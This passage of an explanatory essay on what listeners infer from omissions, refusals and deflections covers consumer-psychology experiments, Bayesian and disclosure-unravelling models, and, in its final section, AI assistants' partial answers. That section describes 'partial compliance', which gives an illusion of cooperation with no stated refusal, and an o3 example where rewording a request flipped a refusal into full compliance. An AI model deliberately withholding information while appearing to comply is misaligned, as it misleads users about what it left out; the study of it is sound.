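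A painful shoulder has few treatments, and an adviser who had to name every useless remedy would never finish. The patient therefore has no particular reason to expect "but not surgery" if surgery isn't a treatment. She does have reason to expect "or surgery" if it is, because she asked for the treatments. Brevity doesn't help her much in interpreting the omission, since "or surgery" is only one word shorter than "but not surgery".

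With other lists, people infer the opposite from an omission. A hiker who asks what to bring and hears "boots, a map and a raincoat" doesn't conclude that trousers are unnecessary, because trousers are too obvious to mention and the guide would have spoken up if hikers were supposed to leave them at home. The patient's case could fall between these two. If she had begun by saying "Everyone I know with this had surgery", she might expect the adviser to warn her if surgery was wrong for her, and equally to confirm it if it was right. His list would then tell her little about surgery, so it would make sense to ask.

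### Omission neglect

The patient already knew about surgery, but many people who ask for a list don't know what should be on it, and psychologists have found that they often fail to notice that anything is missing. Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026) call this omission neglect in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge*.

The experiment closest to the adviser's list comes from Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into categories, and theirs showed why a car might fail to start. Some participants saw six causes, such as a weak battery or a defective fuel system, and a seventh category for all other problems. Others saw only three of those causes and the category for all other problems. Both groups estimated how many of 100 failures each category would account for. Anyone who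 noticed the three missing causes should have moved their share into "all other problems". Instead, participants gave higher figures to the causes that remained. People were "quite insensitive" to what was missing, according to the abstract. They also judged a cause to be more important when the researchers split it into two. An adviser who lists two kinds of injection might therefore make injections seem more important without meaning to.

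Much of the later work concerns products. *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) describes an earlier experiment in which people read either a few good things about a camera or many. Those who knew little or a moderate amount about cameras liked it just as much, and were just as confident, after reading a few as after reading many. The paper reports three further experiments to find out why.

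In the first, 171 undergraduates read four comments about a bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame and styling, and others about its components, warranty, weight and ride. The researchers took the comments away and asked the students to list the four to eight features that matter most in judging a bicycle. On average, the students named 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four that the other group had read about. The comments had shaped their idea of what a buyer should care about.

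Students who knew more about bicycles did this less. The 91 who did worst on a short quiz named, on average, 2.31 of the features they had read about and 1.00 of the others. The 18 who did best named 2.22 and 1.78, a difference that could be due to chance. Eighteen people are too few to show that experts don't do this, but the result fits the case of the patient, who could notice that surgery was missing only because she had read about it.

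The second experiment tested the effect of comparison. Eighty-three psychology students read a transcript of a radio programme, sponsored by a car dealer, that promoted a compact car by giving its price and three good points. Thirty-seven of them also read about a second car with six other good points. On a scale from −4 to +4, the first car scored 1.29 on average among students who read about it alone and 0.66 among those who read about both. The students who read about both cars no longer overrated the importance of the first car's three features. They had learned from the second description what the first had left out. But the researchers acknowledge that the contrast with a car that had twice as many good points could also have made the first look worse. The students who read about both cars weren't significantly less confident in their ratings, and they didn't find the information significantly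 less sufficient.

In the third experiment, the researchers prompted people to think about what was missing. Ninety-eight business students read three good points about a car, then divided 100 per cent of importance among a list of features and a category for all other features. One group's list had only the three features they had read about, and the other's had nine. Students with the short list gave those three features 80.8 per cent, leaving less than a fifth for the catch-all category, whereas students with the long list gave them 34.7 per cent. Students with the short list also rated the car much higher, at 1.65 against 0.31. (The published text prints these two averages in the opposite order, but its wording and conclusions make clear that the longer list lowered the ratings.) The researchers think these students rated the car higher because they exaggerated the importance of the features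 they knew about. The evidence that importance affected the ratings is weaker, because the link was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the length of the list (p = 0.11).

### Whether readers are being careless or trusting

Grice's theory offers a more charitable explanation of these results. The students may have assumed that whoever wrote the descriptions would include whatever mattered most, and so concluded that the features they read about were the important ones. If so, they were reading the list much as the patient reads the adviser's, and their conclusion reassured them about what the writer left out.

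Sanbonmatsu and colleagues accept that this may have contributed but doubt that it explains everything. They think it unlikely that novices would presume a cooperative writer and experts would not. That argument is not very strong, because an expert could make the same presumption and still list the warranty, knowing from experience that warranties matter. Their better argument is that they had asked for up to eight features that the students themselves believed to be most important, which signalled that the four in the description need not be the right ones. The researchers think many people have only a general sense of what matters in a bicycle, so whatever they have just read comes to mind first.

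The experiments measured how much people liked a product and which features they thought important, but did not directly measure what people believed about the missing features. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues cite other research in which people who did consider a missing feature usually assumed that it was average or slightly below. The patient's conclusion that an unmentioned treatment doesn't work is much more negative. People may well neglect missing options more often than missing features. Every car has a repair record, so a buyer who stops to think can work out that the advertisement didn't mention it, but a patient who has never heard of shoulder surgery can't work out that it is missing by thinking harder about physiotherapy.

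In *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014) found that people were more sensitive to missing information, and judged more moderately, when they thought in concrete rather than abstract terms. A patient who pictures her own next few months might therefore notice more missing information than one who asks about shoulder pain in general.

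### Who draws the inference, and who does not

People can overlook a missing half of an argument as easily as a missing feature of a car. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) tested this in *The illusion of information adequacy* with an article about a fictional school that was short of water. Fortune reports that 1,261 adults took part in three groups. One group read only the reasons for merging with a school that had enough water, another read only the reasons for staying separate, and the third read both. People who had read only one side thought they had about as much of the information they needed as the third group did, and felt just as competent to decide. Their decisions depended heavily on which side they had read, yet they expected most other people to decide as they had.

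Those readers had no missing argument in mind, so they drew no conclusion from its absence. People who could suspect a motive don't always draw a conclusion either. *Missing Product Information Doesn’t Bother Consumers as Much as It Should* describes experiments in which people were "much too forgiving" when sellers deliberately withheld information. In the helpline example, a caller might know that an insurer runs the service and still not wonder what the adviser has left out.

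People who notice an omission can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. According to Kardes and colleagues, people who recognise that information is incomplete often fill the gap with inferences, which create an illusion of knowledge and make them more confident. The patient who has read about surgery could notice that the adviser didn't mention it, conclude that it doesn't work, and treat this as a fact about surgery, when it is only her guess about why the adviser listed only three options.

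She can still check the guess by asking, "What about surgery?" A caller who has read nothing can't ask that, because she doesn't know surgery is an option. Although she needs the adviser's list the most, she is the least likely to notice a gap in it. She will choose among the three treatments listed and may well feel sure that she has considered them all.

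## How much a non-answer reveals: probability and disclosure

When the colleague says "I'd rather not say", the asker has some reason to think worse of the new manager. How much worse depends on how often the colleague would refuse if the manager were bad and how often she would refuse if the manager were fine. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines these two rates with what the asker believed beforehand.

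### Bayes' rule for a refusal

Let H be the hypothesis that the manager is bad, and R the colleague's refusal. Then:

P(H | R) = P(R | H) × P(H) / [P(R | H) × P(H) + P(R | ¬H) × P(¬H)]

P(H) is the prior probability, which is how likely the asker thought H was before asking. P(H | R) is how likely H is given the refusal.

Suppose the asker thinks that one new manager in five is bad. The colleague refuses to answer with probability 0.9 if the manager is bad and 0.1 if not. In a hundred such conversations, 20 would be about bad managers, and 18 of those would end in a refusal. Of the 80 about other managers, 8 would end in a refusal. So 18 of the 26 refusals would concern bad managers, and a refusal raises the probability that the manager is bad from 0.2 to about 0.69.

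The calculation is easier with odds. The asker starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the manager is bad. The refusal is nine times as probable if the manager is bad as if not, so its likelihood ratio is nine. Multiplying the odds by nine gives 9 to 4, which is again a probability of about 0.69. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the refusal is as evidence, because it alone determines how far the odds move.

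| Chance of refusing if the manager is bad | Chance of refusing if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.20 |

The colleague is equally likely to refuse to answer about a bad manager in all three rows, so an asker who reasons "she'd certainly refuse if he were bad" still needs to consider how likely she would be to refuse if he weren't. In the last row she is pooling, which means giving the same non-answer whatever the truth is, so the asker learns nothing about the manager. Refusals can be strong evidence even when they are rare. If she refused in only 0.9 per cent of conversations about bad managers and 0.1 per cent of the others, the ratio would still be nine.

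If a refusal counts against the manager, the colleague's willingness to answer must count in the manager's favour. In the first row, the probability that the manager is bad falls to about 0.03 once the colleague starts to answer, before the asker has considered what she says. It would be a mistake to think worse of the manager both when the colleague refuses and when she answers, unless the answer itself is unfavourable.

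In practice the asker has to estimate the two rates from people's reasons for refusing. Suppose half of all colleagues never discuss managers with anyone, and the rest behave as in the first row. The overall refusal rates become 0.95 and 0.55, so a refusal raises the probability only to about 0.30. A harmless explanation weakens the inference in Swanson's account of omissions because it makes refusals more common when there is nothing to hide. Fear of being overheard strengthens the inference because it discourages only criticism.

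How much a second refusal adds depends on whether it is independent of the first. If another colleague refuses independently, with the same rates as in the first row, the asker multiplies the odds by nine again and reaches a probability of about 0.95. If both colleagues refused because discretion is the habit in their office, the second refusal adds very little.

### Why silence can unravel

The rates of 0.9 and 0.1 were assumptions about the colleague. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how such rates could follow from a speaker's interests, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. Both considered sellers who know how good their product is and can keep quiet about it, but can't successfully lie.

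Suppose every used car has an inspection report with a score between 0 and 1, and all scores are equally likely. The seller can show the report or withhold it. Buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect.

1. If no seller showed a report, buyers would pay the average, 0.5.
2. A seller with a score of 0.8 would then get more by showing it, as would anyone with a score above 0.5.
3. Buyers would realise that the silent sellers had scores below 0.5, and would pay them only 0.25.
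4. Sellers with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 would now do better by showing their reports, so buyers would cut their offer to silent sellers to 0.125, and so on.

Economists call this unravelling. It stops only at the seller with a score of 0, who gets nothing either way. Buyers and sellers can reach this result without going through the rounds one at a time. If sellers with different scores stay silent, buyers pay them all the group's average, so the best of them would gain by disclosing and the group's silence can't last. Only a seller with the worst car may stay silent, so by Bayes' rule silence identifies the worst car with certainty.

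If markets worked like this, governments would have little reason to make sellers disclose what they know. But the result depends on several assumptions:

- The seller knows the quality, and buyers know that the seller knows.
- The seller can prove the quality, and buyers would catch any false report.
- Disclosure costs the seller nothing.
- The seller wants buyers to think the quality is as high as possible, and everyone agrees on what counts as high.
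- Buyers notice that the seller has said nothing.
- Buyers interpret silence sceptically, and sellers expect them to.

Even a small cost of disclosure stops the unravelling early. If showing a report costs 0.1, sellers with scores below 0.2 keep quiet. Their average score is then 0.1, so a seller with a score of exactly 0.2 ends up with 0.1 whether or not he shows his report. This assumes that buyers notice the silence, but omission neglect was common in the experiments on cars and bicycles.

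The colleague's case meets few of these conditions. She can't prove that the manager is good, and she gains little if the asker believes it. She may not know whether the manager is good, and politeness or fear may keep her from criticising. Unravelling better fits a job applicant who has a certificate of her exam results. Most applicants with good results will mention them, so an employer may reasonably suspect that one who leaves them out did badly.

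### When some sellers have nothing to disclose

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), a study of how companies report to investors, drops the assumption that buyers know the seller has information. In his model, investors can't tell whether a silent company is hiding bad news or has no news, and a company with no news can't prove that it has none. Companies with bad news can therefore stay silent without investors being able to distinguish them from companies with no news.

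The used cars can show how far this goes. Suppose only half the sellers have had their cars inspected, and the others know no more than the buyers do. Let *t* be the score at which an informed seller is indifferent between showing the report and hiding it. Sellers with scores above *t* show their reports. The silent sellers then fall into two groups:

- The uninformed sellers, who make up half of all sellers. Their cars have an average quality of 1/2.
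- The informed sellers with scores below *t*, who make up *t*/2 of all sellers. Their cars have an average quality of *t*/2.

Buyers pay a silent seller the average quality of these two groups together:

price = (1/2 × 1/2 + *t*/2 × *t*/2) / (1/2 + *t*/2) = (1 + *t*²) / (2 + 2*t*)

An informed seller with a score of exactly *t* must get the same price by disclosing as by staying silent, so the price after silence must equal *t*. This gives *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Informed sellers disclose scores above this value and stay silent otherwise.

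Of every 1,000 sellers, about 293 show a report and 707 say nothing. About 500 of the silent sellers don't know their car's score, and 207 are hiding a low one. A buyer who meets a silent seller should lower her estimate of the car from 0.5 to 0.414, not to 0. The drop is small because sellers with cars worse than 0.414 always keep quiet and sellers with better cars keep quiet half the time, so silence is only twice as probable for the worse cars (a likelihood ratio of 2).

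Sellers who know nothing lose money because of this. Their cars are worth 0.5 on average but sell for 0.414, and the difference goes to the sellers who are hiding low scores. Uninformed sellers could say "I honestly don't know", but so could the sellers with something to hide. An honest colleague who has never worked with the manager would face a similar problem if the asker suspected she was only being tactful.

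The share of informed sellers corresponds to how strongly hearers hold the competence assumption. If a share *q* of sellers is informed, the threshold is √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)). When nine sellers in ten are informed, it falls to about 0.24. Even when 99 in 100 are, sellers with scores below about 0.09 can still hide. Full unravelling returns only when buyers are certain that every seller knows. How easily sellers can learn their scores therefore matters. If an inspection were cheap and quick, buyers would assume that nearly every seller had had one, so a seller who claimed not to know would do worse than if inspections were rare.

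### Receivers who are not sceptical enough

In Dye's model, silent sellers with bad cars do well even though buyers reason perfectly. Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021) tested whether real people reason as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, using a laboratory game that removed most of the other obstacles to unravelling.

The game paired a sender with a receiver. The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and had to either report it truthfully or leave the report blank. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more the closer the guess was, the sender earned more the higher it was, and both knew this.

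Every sender knew the number and could report it for free, so neither ignorance nor cost could explain a blank report. If no sender reported, the receiver's best guess would be 3, so senders with a 4 or a 5 would report. The average of the remaining numbers is 2, so senders with a 3 would report as well, and then so would those with a 2. A sceptical receiver should end up guessing 1 whenever the report is blank.

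The senders didn't go that far. They reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Jin and colleagues also asked both players what they expected. How much a sender withheld depended strongly on how she expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough. Both their guesses and their stated beliefs were too generous, so they hadn't simply failed to act on a correct suspicion.

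This can persist. Suppose receivers guess 2.5 when the report is blank. A sender with a 2 does better by saying nothing, and a sender with a 3 does better by reporting. Only 1s and 2s stay hidden, and they average 1.5, so receivers guess one point too high. No sender has a reason to change, though, because each is already responding sensibly to that guess. Unravelling depends on senders with middling news fearing what receivers will think of silence, and a guess of 2.5 gives them little reason to.

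The receivers were too trusting without repeated feedback, so the result shows less about people who play the same game many times and learn the number after each guess. But most buyers are more like the receivers without feedback, since a customer who buys from a silent seller may never learn what other silent sellers were hiding. In a VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure, economists concluded that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

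The receivers in the game made a modest error by giving silence too little weight as evidence. They knew that the sender wanted a high guess and, unlike the shoppers who overlook missing features, they had a blank report in front of them. Someone reading an adviser's list with an option missing has much less to alert them to the omission.

### People who dislike those who won't answer

Experiments on personal questions seem to show the opposite. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments on how people judge someone who declines to answer. It calls those who answer "revealers" and those who decline "hiders".

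In the first experiment, 126 people read two strangers' answers to a questionnaire and chose which stranger they would rather date. One question was whether the strangers had ever neglected to tell a partner about a sexually transmitted disease. The revealer had answered "frequently", and the hider had ticked "Choose not to answer". According to the Los Angeles Times' *On job applications and dating websites, it's better to reveal* (2016), 64 per cent preferred the revealer. In an interview in the Harvard Gazette's *Research gives edge to fessing up* (2016), Leslie John said she found this surprising, because the answers the hider did give were just as unsavoury as the revealer's, and on the unanswered questions the hider could at worst match the revealer.

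Two further experiments tested whether people disliked missing answers or the decision to withhold them. Participants rated how interested they would be in dating a revealer, a hider who had declined two questions, and a third person who had answered everything but had lost some answers to a supposed computer glitch. The revealer attracted the most interest and the hider the least. A glitch is equally likely whatever the answer was, so its likelihood ratio is one, and readers should think no worse of the person it affects. Choosing not to answer may be evidence about the answer, so ranking the hider below the person affected by the glitch is consistent with Bayes' rule.

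The hiring experiment is harder to explain as an inference about the missing answer. Akpan (2016), in *Clinton's critical mistake in handling her email release*, describes how 178 people pretended to be employers and chose between two applicants. A form had asked both applicants for the lowest grade they had ever received on a final exam. One admitted to an F and the other chose not to answer. Eighty-nine per cent of the participants hired the one with the F.

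Participants guessed a significantly higher lowest score for the hider than for the applicant with the F, although John had expected people to assume the worst about whatever a hider left out. Yet they judged the hider less trustworthy, penalising the refusal itself. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* reports that the penalty applied even when the hidden fact reflected well on the person, in questions about giving blood.

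Choosing between imaginary applicants has no real consequences, so the researchers also used the trust game, a standard experiment in economics. Player A received $5 and could send any part of it to Player B. The researchers tripled whatever A sent, and B decided how much to return. Before choosing, A learned whether B had answered some personal questions or declined to. Players sent less to hiders than to revealers, and hiders returned less.

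John says that the researchers randomly assigned some of the B players to be hiders. If so, hiding was poor evidence of how generous a B player would be, because it didn't depend on the player's character. The A players had no way to know that, and they relied on a sign that may be useful elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that the dislike of hiders isn't always a sound judgement about the person hiding.

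People with something to hide don't anticipate this reaction. The researchers asked 103 people to imagine that they sometimes smoked marijuana and had to answer the question "Have you ever done drugs?" on a job application. Seventy per cent chose not to answer. A group of similar size, playing the employers, preferred the applicant who said yes to the one who didn't answer. John conjectures that people see how others react to an embarrassing admission, whether in a Facebook comment or on a friend's face, but seldom see the trust they lose by withholding one. The same lack of feedback left the receivers in the number game too trusting.

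Not answering seems to matter only when someone expects an answer. John thinks a job interviewer who never asked about drugs won't notice that an applicant hasn't mentioned them. The psychologist Dana Carney, who did not take part in the research, made a similar point to Akpan about public figures. She thought that Beyoncé and Jay-Z could say little about an incident in a lift because it was a private matter. She saw Hillary Clinton's emails differently because Clinton's use of a personal account raised questions of national security and the emails could help people understand her as a possible leader. Discover noted that Match.com softened refusals by displaying a declined question as "I'll tell you later!", which suggested that an answer was still to come.

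The dislike has several possible explanations, which the experiments don't completely separate. John emphasises that people become close through disclosure, so refusing to disclose seems unfriendly. Carney suggested that a hider makes the observer do more work, because the observer has to consider whether the person is concealing something or just private. She also thought that people might take a refusal as a sign that the person would be willing to lie. Only this last explanation involves an inference about the hider's honesty. The first two could make people like a hider less without changing their beliefs about the hider, but they could hardly explain the lower ratings of trustworthiness on their own.

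### Judging the fact and judging the person

The two sets of experiments asked people different questions, so their results don't contradict each other, even though receivers in the number game made too little of silence and the employers made too much of it. The receivers had to estimate the hidden fact, while the employers had to judge the person hiding it. When the employers did estimate the hidden fact, they were no harder on the hider than on the applicant with the F. Akpan reports that they thought both had probably received a failing grade, and that they guessed a higher score for the hider.

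A refusal can be strong evidence on one question and weak evidence on the other. Suppose 20 per cent of applicants are untrustworthy, and that untrustworthy applicants refuse to state their worst grade 30 per cent of the time, while the others refuse 10 per cent of the time. A refusal then raises the probability that an applicant is untrustworthy to about 0.43, while any answer lowers it to about 0.16. An employer who cares more about honesty than about one exam could reasonably hire the applicant who disclosed an F over the one who refused to answer, even if she believed the one who refused had done better.

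This makes it hard to say how much of the reaction to hiders is excessive. In the number game, the researchers knew every hidden number, so they could measure how far off each guess was. They had no such measure of an imaginary job applicant's trustworthiness. The trust game provides the best evidence of overreaction because the researchers had decided who would hide, though it concerns small sums between strangers. The blood donation result also suggests overreaction, since few people would have a dishonest reason for keeping quiet about a good deed. In the hiring and dating experiments, the participants may have been too harsh, or they may have valued candour more than the researchers expected.

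The settings also differ. In the number game, the numbers came from chance, and keeping quiet about a 1 was normal and reflected on nobody. The questions about disease, drugs and grades concerned the person's own conduct, and a box marked "Choose not to answer" made the refusal obvious. People seem quick to treat refusal as a fault when it concerns someone's conduct, but slow to treat it as information when it concerns a product or a number. None of these experiments varied the two separately, so this is a guess about why the results differ. A more direct test would ask receivers to guess a hidden personal fact for money and also to rate the person hiding it.

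Senders in the number game correctly expected receivers to be lenient, and they profited from hiding. But people who imagined that they smoked marijuana wrongly expected to do better by hiding it. Akpan reports that Cait Lamberton, who studies consumer behaviour, warned that this doesn't mean they should admit it, because an employer might like an applicant for being straightforward and still not hire them.

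When the colleague says "I'd rather not say," the asker may make both mistakes at once, thinking too well of the manager and too badly of the colleague. She might reduce the second by giving a reason clearly outside her control, such as a rule against discussing managers. The computer glitch study suggests this might help, since participants preferred the person whose answers were lost by accident to the one who withheld them. But a rule is not an accident, and the asker might wonder why she didn't say, "I'm not supposed to talk about it, but you'll be fine."

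## Changing the subject: deflections and partial answers

When the colleague says "I'd rather not say", the asker knows that the question is still open. If the colleague says "The office is lovely" instead, the question is just as open, but the colleague hasn't acknowledged it. Schegloff's work explains why people notice when a question gets no response. A deflection is a response, and it may sound enough like an answer to pass for one.

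A deflection therefore gets the colleague out of answering only if the asker doesn't notice it or lets it go. An asker who doesn't notice will treat the remark as an answer and reason about it much as the stranded driver reasoned about the garage. They will assume that the colleague thinks the office has some bearing on the manager, and may conclude she means that people are happy working there. The asker then thinks better of the manager, and if the office really is lovely, the colleague has misled them without lying.

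An asker who notices that someone has changed the subject has to work out why. In Grice's tea party example, one guest insults Mrs X and another responds by talking about the weather. On Grice's account, the second guest openly refuses to make his remark relevant. He implicates that nobody should discuss the insult, and perhaps that the first guest has committed a social gaffe. Grice thought such examples might be rare, because here the speaker really does violate the maxim of Relation. When a driver who has run out of petrol is told that there is a garage nearby, the remark becomes relevant once the driver supposes that the garage is open. No supposition about the weather would make it bear on Mrs X, so the guests can make sense only of the speaker's decision to mention it.

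The listener also has to see that the speaker changed the subject on purpose. Suppose someone asks a colleague what the manager is like. If she looks hard at the asker and says slowly that the office is lovely, she is flouting the maxim of relation, and the asker will probably conclude that she thinks badly of the manager. If she says it brightly and goes straight on to talk about the canteen, she is quietly violating the maxim and hoping the asker won't notice. An asker who does notice may form the same low opinion of the manager and think less of the colleague as well.

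Noticing a deflection doesn't get the question answered, though. Maurice Schweitzer, who studies negotiation, gave Knowledge at Wharton the example of Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. When asked whether he would release his tax returns, Trump would ask about Hillary Clinton's emails. Reporters at his testier press conferences often repeated their original questions, usually without getting an answer. By then the deflection amounted to a refusal, and the public could draw the same conclusions from it.

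### Answering a similar question

In *The Artful Dodger*, Todd Rogers and Michael Norton (2011) tested how often listeners notice a deflection. They staged a mock political debate in which one speaker gave the same answer, about universal health care, whatever the moderator asked. In the first of four studies, 333 people watched a four-minute clip in which the moderator asked him about either health care or illegal drug use. Viewers then picked the topic of the question from four options.

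Of the people who saw the speaker answer a question about health care, 85 per cent picked the question's topic correctly. When he gave the same answer to a question about drugs, only 45 per cent did, and 40 per cent thought the question had been about health care. The answer wasn't ambiguous, since 94 per cent of the 48 other people who read it on paper matched it to health care. Many viewers seem to have inferred the question from the answer because they presumed the answer was relevant.

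Rogers and Norton think this happens because attention is limited and listeners use most of it to decide whether they like and trust the speaker. To test this, they told some viewers to focus on how they felt about the speakers, told others to check whether the speakers answered the questions, and gave a third group no instructions. Of the viewers who were checking, 69 per cent remembered the question about drugs, against 25 per cent of those focusing on their feelings and 39 per cent of those without instructions. The last two figures did not differ significantly, which Rogers and Norton take as a sign that people judge the speaker by default. With only about 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference between those two groups, but the effect of telling people to check is clear.

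The deflection also has to stay fairly close to the question. In the second study, 243 people listened to the debate, and each heard the moderator ask about health care, drugs or the War on Terror. Seventy per cent of those asked to follow the terrorism version remembered the question, compared with 54 per cent for drugs and 82 per cent for health care. Listeners also rated the speaker on a six-point scale that combined trust, liking, honesty and capability. He scored 2.75 when he ignored the question about terrorism, 3.28 when he ignored the one about drugs and 3.46 when he answered the one about health care.

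Rogers and Norton count a listener who remembers the question as having detected the dodge, but a listener could remember the question without seeing the answer as a dodge. People who remembered the question about terrorism thought considerably worse of the speaker than those who forgot it, while remembering the question about drugs made almost no difference to ratings. Some of those who remembered the drug question may have thought that health care was a reasonable thing to bring up, since addiction is a health problem. Others may have noticed the switch and not minded. So the similar answer may have succeeded partly because listeners forgot the question and partly because those who remembered it let the answer pass.

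Listeners can even prefer a fluent deflection to a halting answer to the question asked. In the third study, the speaker sometimes answered the right question in the same words but with added pauses and "um"s. Viewers rated him 2.78 for the halting answer and 3.24 for a fluent answer to the wrong question.

The fourth study tested a remedy that some television networks have used in debates, keeping the question on the screen during the answer. With the question displayed, 88 per cent of viewers remembered that it was about drugs, compared with 39 per cent when it wasn't. Rogers and Norton warn that captions are often too vague to help, since almost any remark about money fits a caption like "the economy". The 39 per cent also shouldn't be taken as a stable estimate, because in the third study 67 per cent remembered the same question without any caption.

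All these people were watching someone else's conversation. The person who asked about the manager has a reason to want the answer, so they may be harder to deflect. But talking to someone also takes attention, and Rogers and Norton leave open which effect is stronger.

### Answering a question with a question

Bradford Bitterly and Schweitzer put some of their participants in the asker's position. *The economic and interpersonal consequences of deflecting direct questions* (2020) reports eight experiments on one kind of deflection, which is to answer a direct question with another question. (Bitterly and Schweitzer reserve the word "deflection" for this, and call it dodging when someone answers a different question, as the speaker in the debate did.)

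HKUST (2022), from the Hong Kong university where Bitterly works, describes experiments in which participants sold a painting to a research assistant playing a buyer from a script. Participants knew they could charge more if the buyer already owned a piece from the same collection, so they had reason to ask. Buyers who admitted to owning one were liked and trusted but paid more. Those who declined to say paid less, but sellers liked and trusted them somewhat less. Buyers who replied "How much do you want for this piece?" also paid less than the honest ones, and were liked and trusted more than those who declined. Buyers who lied paid the least, but sellers trusted them much less after finding out.

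Participants in another experiment only read a transcript, whose wording appears in *How to Respond to Questions in Negotiation*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. A dealer asks a prospective buyer whether he knows the work of Jim Brine, a fictional artist who has died. The buyer owns another painting in the series. He might say that he owns it, say that he isn't prepared to discuss his collection, or claim never to have heard of Brine. He might also say truthfully that he's no professional collector, talk about paintings in other galleries, or ask, "Didn't he pass away recently?"

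At first, the lie, the misleading truth and the remark about other galleries all did better for the buyer than the question about Brine's death. Once participants learned that the buyer had been hiding something, the question did better than the other three, perhaps because it contains nothing false and hardly anything misleading. A buyer who says he isn't a professional collector is trying to make the dealer believe something, while asking about Brine's death mainly changes the subject.

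Bitterly and Schweitzer explain the results by the motives people infer. People see a refusal as an attempt to hide information and a deflecting question as an attempt to learn something. Consistent with this, participants liked a follow-up question better than an unrelated one. Schweitzer adds that a person who deflects with a question breaks the rule that people should answer questions, while relying on the other person to obey it. Most people did answer, and Bitterly was surprised that the majority never returned to their original question, even when they could earn money by doing so.

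The sellers may not have been wholly naive. Suppose half of all buyers own another piece. Thirty per cent of owners refuse to say whether they do, and so do 3 per cent of non-owners, who just value their privacy. A refusal is then ten times as likely from an owner, and it raises the probability of ownership from 0.5 to about 0.91. But if 60 per cent of owners and 30 per cent of non-owners reply by asking about the price, that reply raises the probability only to about 0.67. An owner who asks about the price is hard to tell from a buyer who is simply curious, much as Dye's companies that withhold news are hard to tell from those that have none. The question should still make the seller somewhat suspicious, and it should certainly prompt her to ask again.

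Schweitzer puts some of the responsibility on the person who asked. He told Knowledge at Wharton that if he asks a question and goes along with the other person's deflection, "it's still really my fault." That is fair to a seller who could have repeated her question, but less fair to the debate's viewers, who had forgotten the question and couldn't interrupt anyway.

### Partial answers from AI assistants

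The speaker in the debate answered the wrong question. A partial answer addresses the right question but leaves something out, which makes it harder to notice. AI assistants now give partial answers deliberately. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues call this partial compliance, which they define as a reply that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, with no statement of refusal. They say it creates "an illusion of compliance", and users in their study rated it above other ways of declining. They distinguish it from redirection, where the assistant says that it can't give specifics and offers something related.

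OpenAI's version is called safe completion. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI had previously trained its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. As a result, rewording a request could easily change the answer. The researchers used two differently worded prompts to ask o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the same details of an electrical circuit for setting off a pyrotechnic charge. o3 answered in full when the prompt read like a technical specification, but said only that it couldn't help when the prompt began by asking how to light the charge from a distance.

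The new method judges the reply instead. In the first stage of training, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response:

- a direct answer, when the request is harmless;
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail, when OpenAI's policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it outright;
- a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives, when the model can't safely help even in part.

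In the second stage, automated graders score each reply from 0 to 1 for safety (*s*) and helpfulness (*h*), and the model's reward is *h* × *s*. A complete but clearly dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare "I can't help with that" is perfectly safe but close to useless, so its reward is almost 0. A general overview that scored 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety would get 0.6. The model therefore learns to say as much as the policy allows. If asked for the most effective methods of stealing cars, for instance, it may describe commonly known ones in broad terms. If the user states an intention to do harm, under the policy it should decline to give even this general description.

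Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts to compare two models that differed only in this part of their training. The model trained on safe completions was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and more helpful when its replies were safe. Human reviewers also compared the two models' replies to requests about illicit behaviour. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87 per cent of the other's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53 per cent of the time, and the other's 30 per cent. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but the reviewers didn't know which model had written which reply and judged safety for themselves. Yuan and colleagues report no score for whether users could tell that something was missing.

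The reward doesn't clearly determine whether a model will tell users that it is leaving something out. Helpfulness includes credit for "transparent, well-reasoned refusals", and the examples of refusal give a reason. But the description of a safe completion doesn't mention telling users about omissions, and a general answer could score well for helpfulness without doing so. In the paper's example, GPT-5 responded to the first version of the circuit request by apologising that it couldn't provide detailed instructions, listing the kinds of detail it was leaving out and explaining that they could enable harm. It then pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) goes further by design, aiming to keep the refusal and shape the rest of the reply into explanation and alternatives, rather than replace the refusal with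 safe content.

### What a user can infer from a partial answer

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, and the assistant's developer doesn't want it to give figures. The assistant could reply, "I can't give specific doses, but the limit depends on your weight, your liver and what else you take." The user learns that there is a limit, that the assistant won't state it, and that a pharmacist or the leaflet might. Or the assistant could leave out the refusal and say only that the limit depends on those factors.

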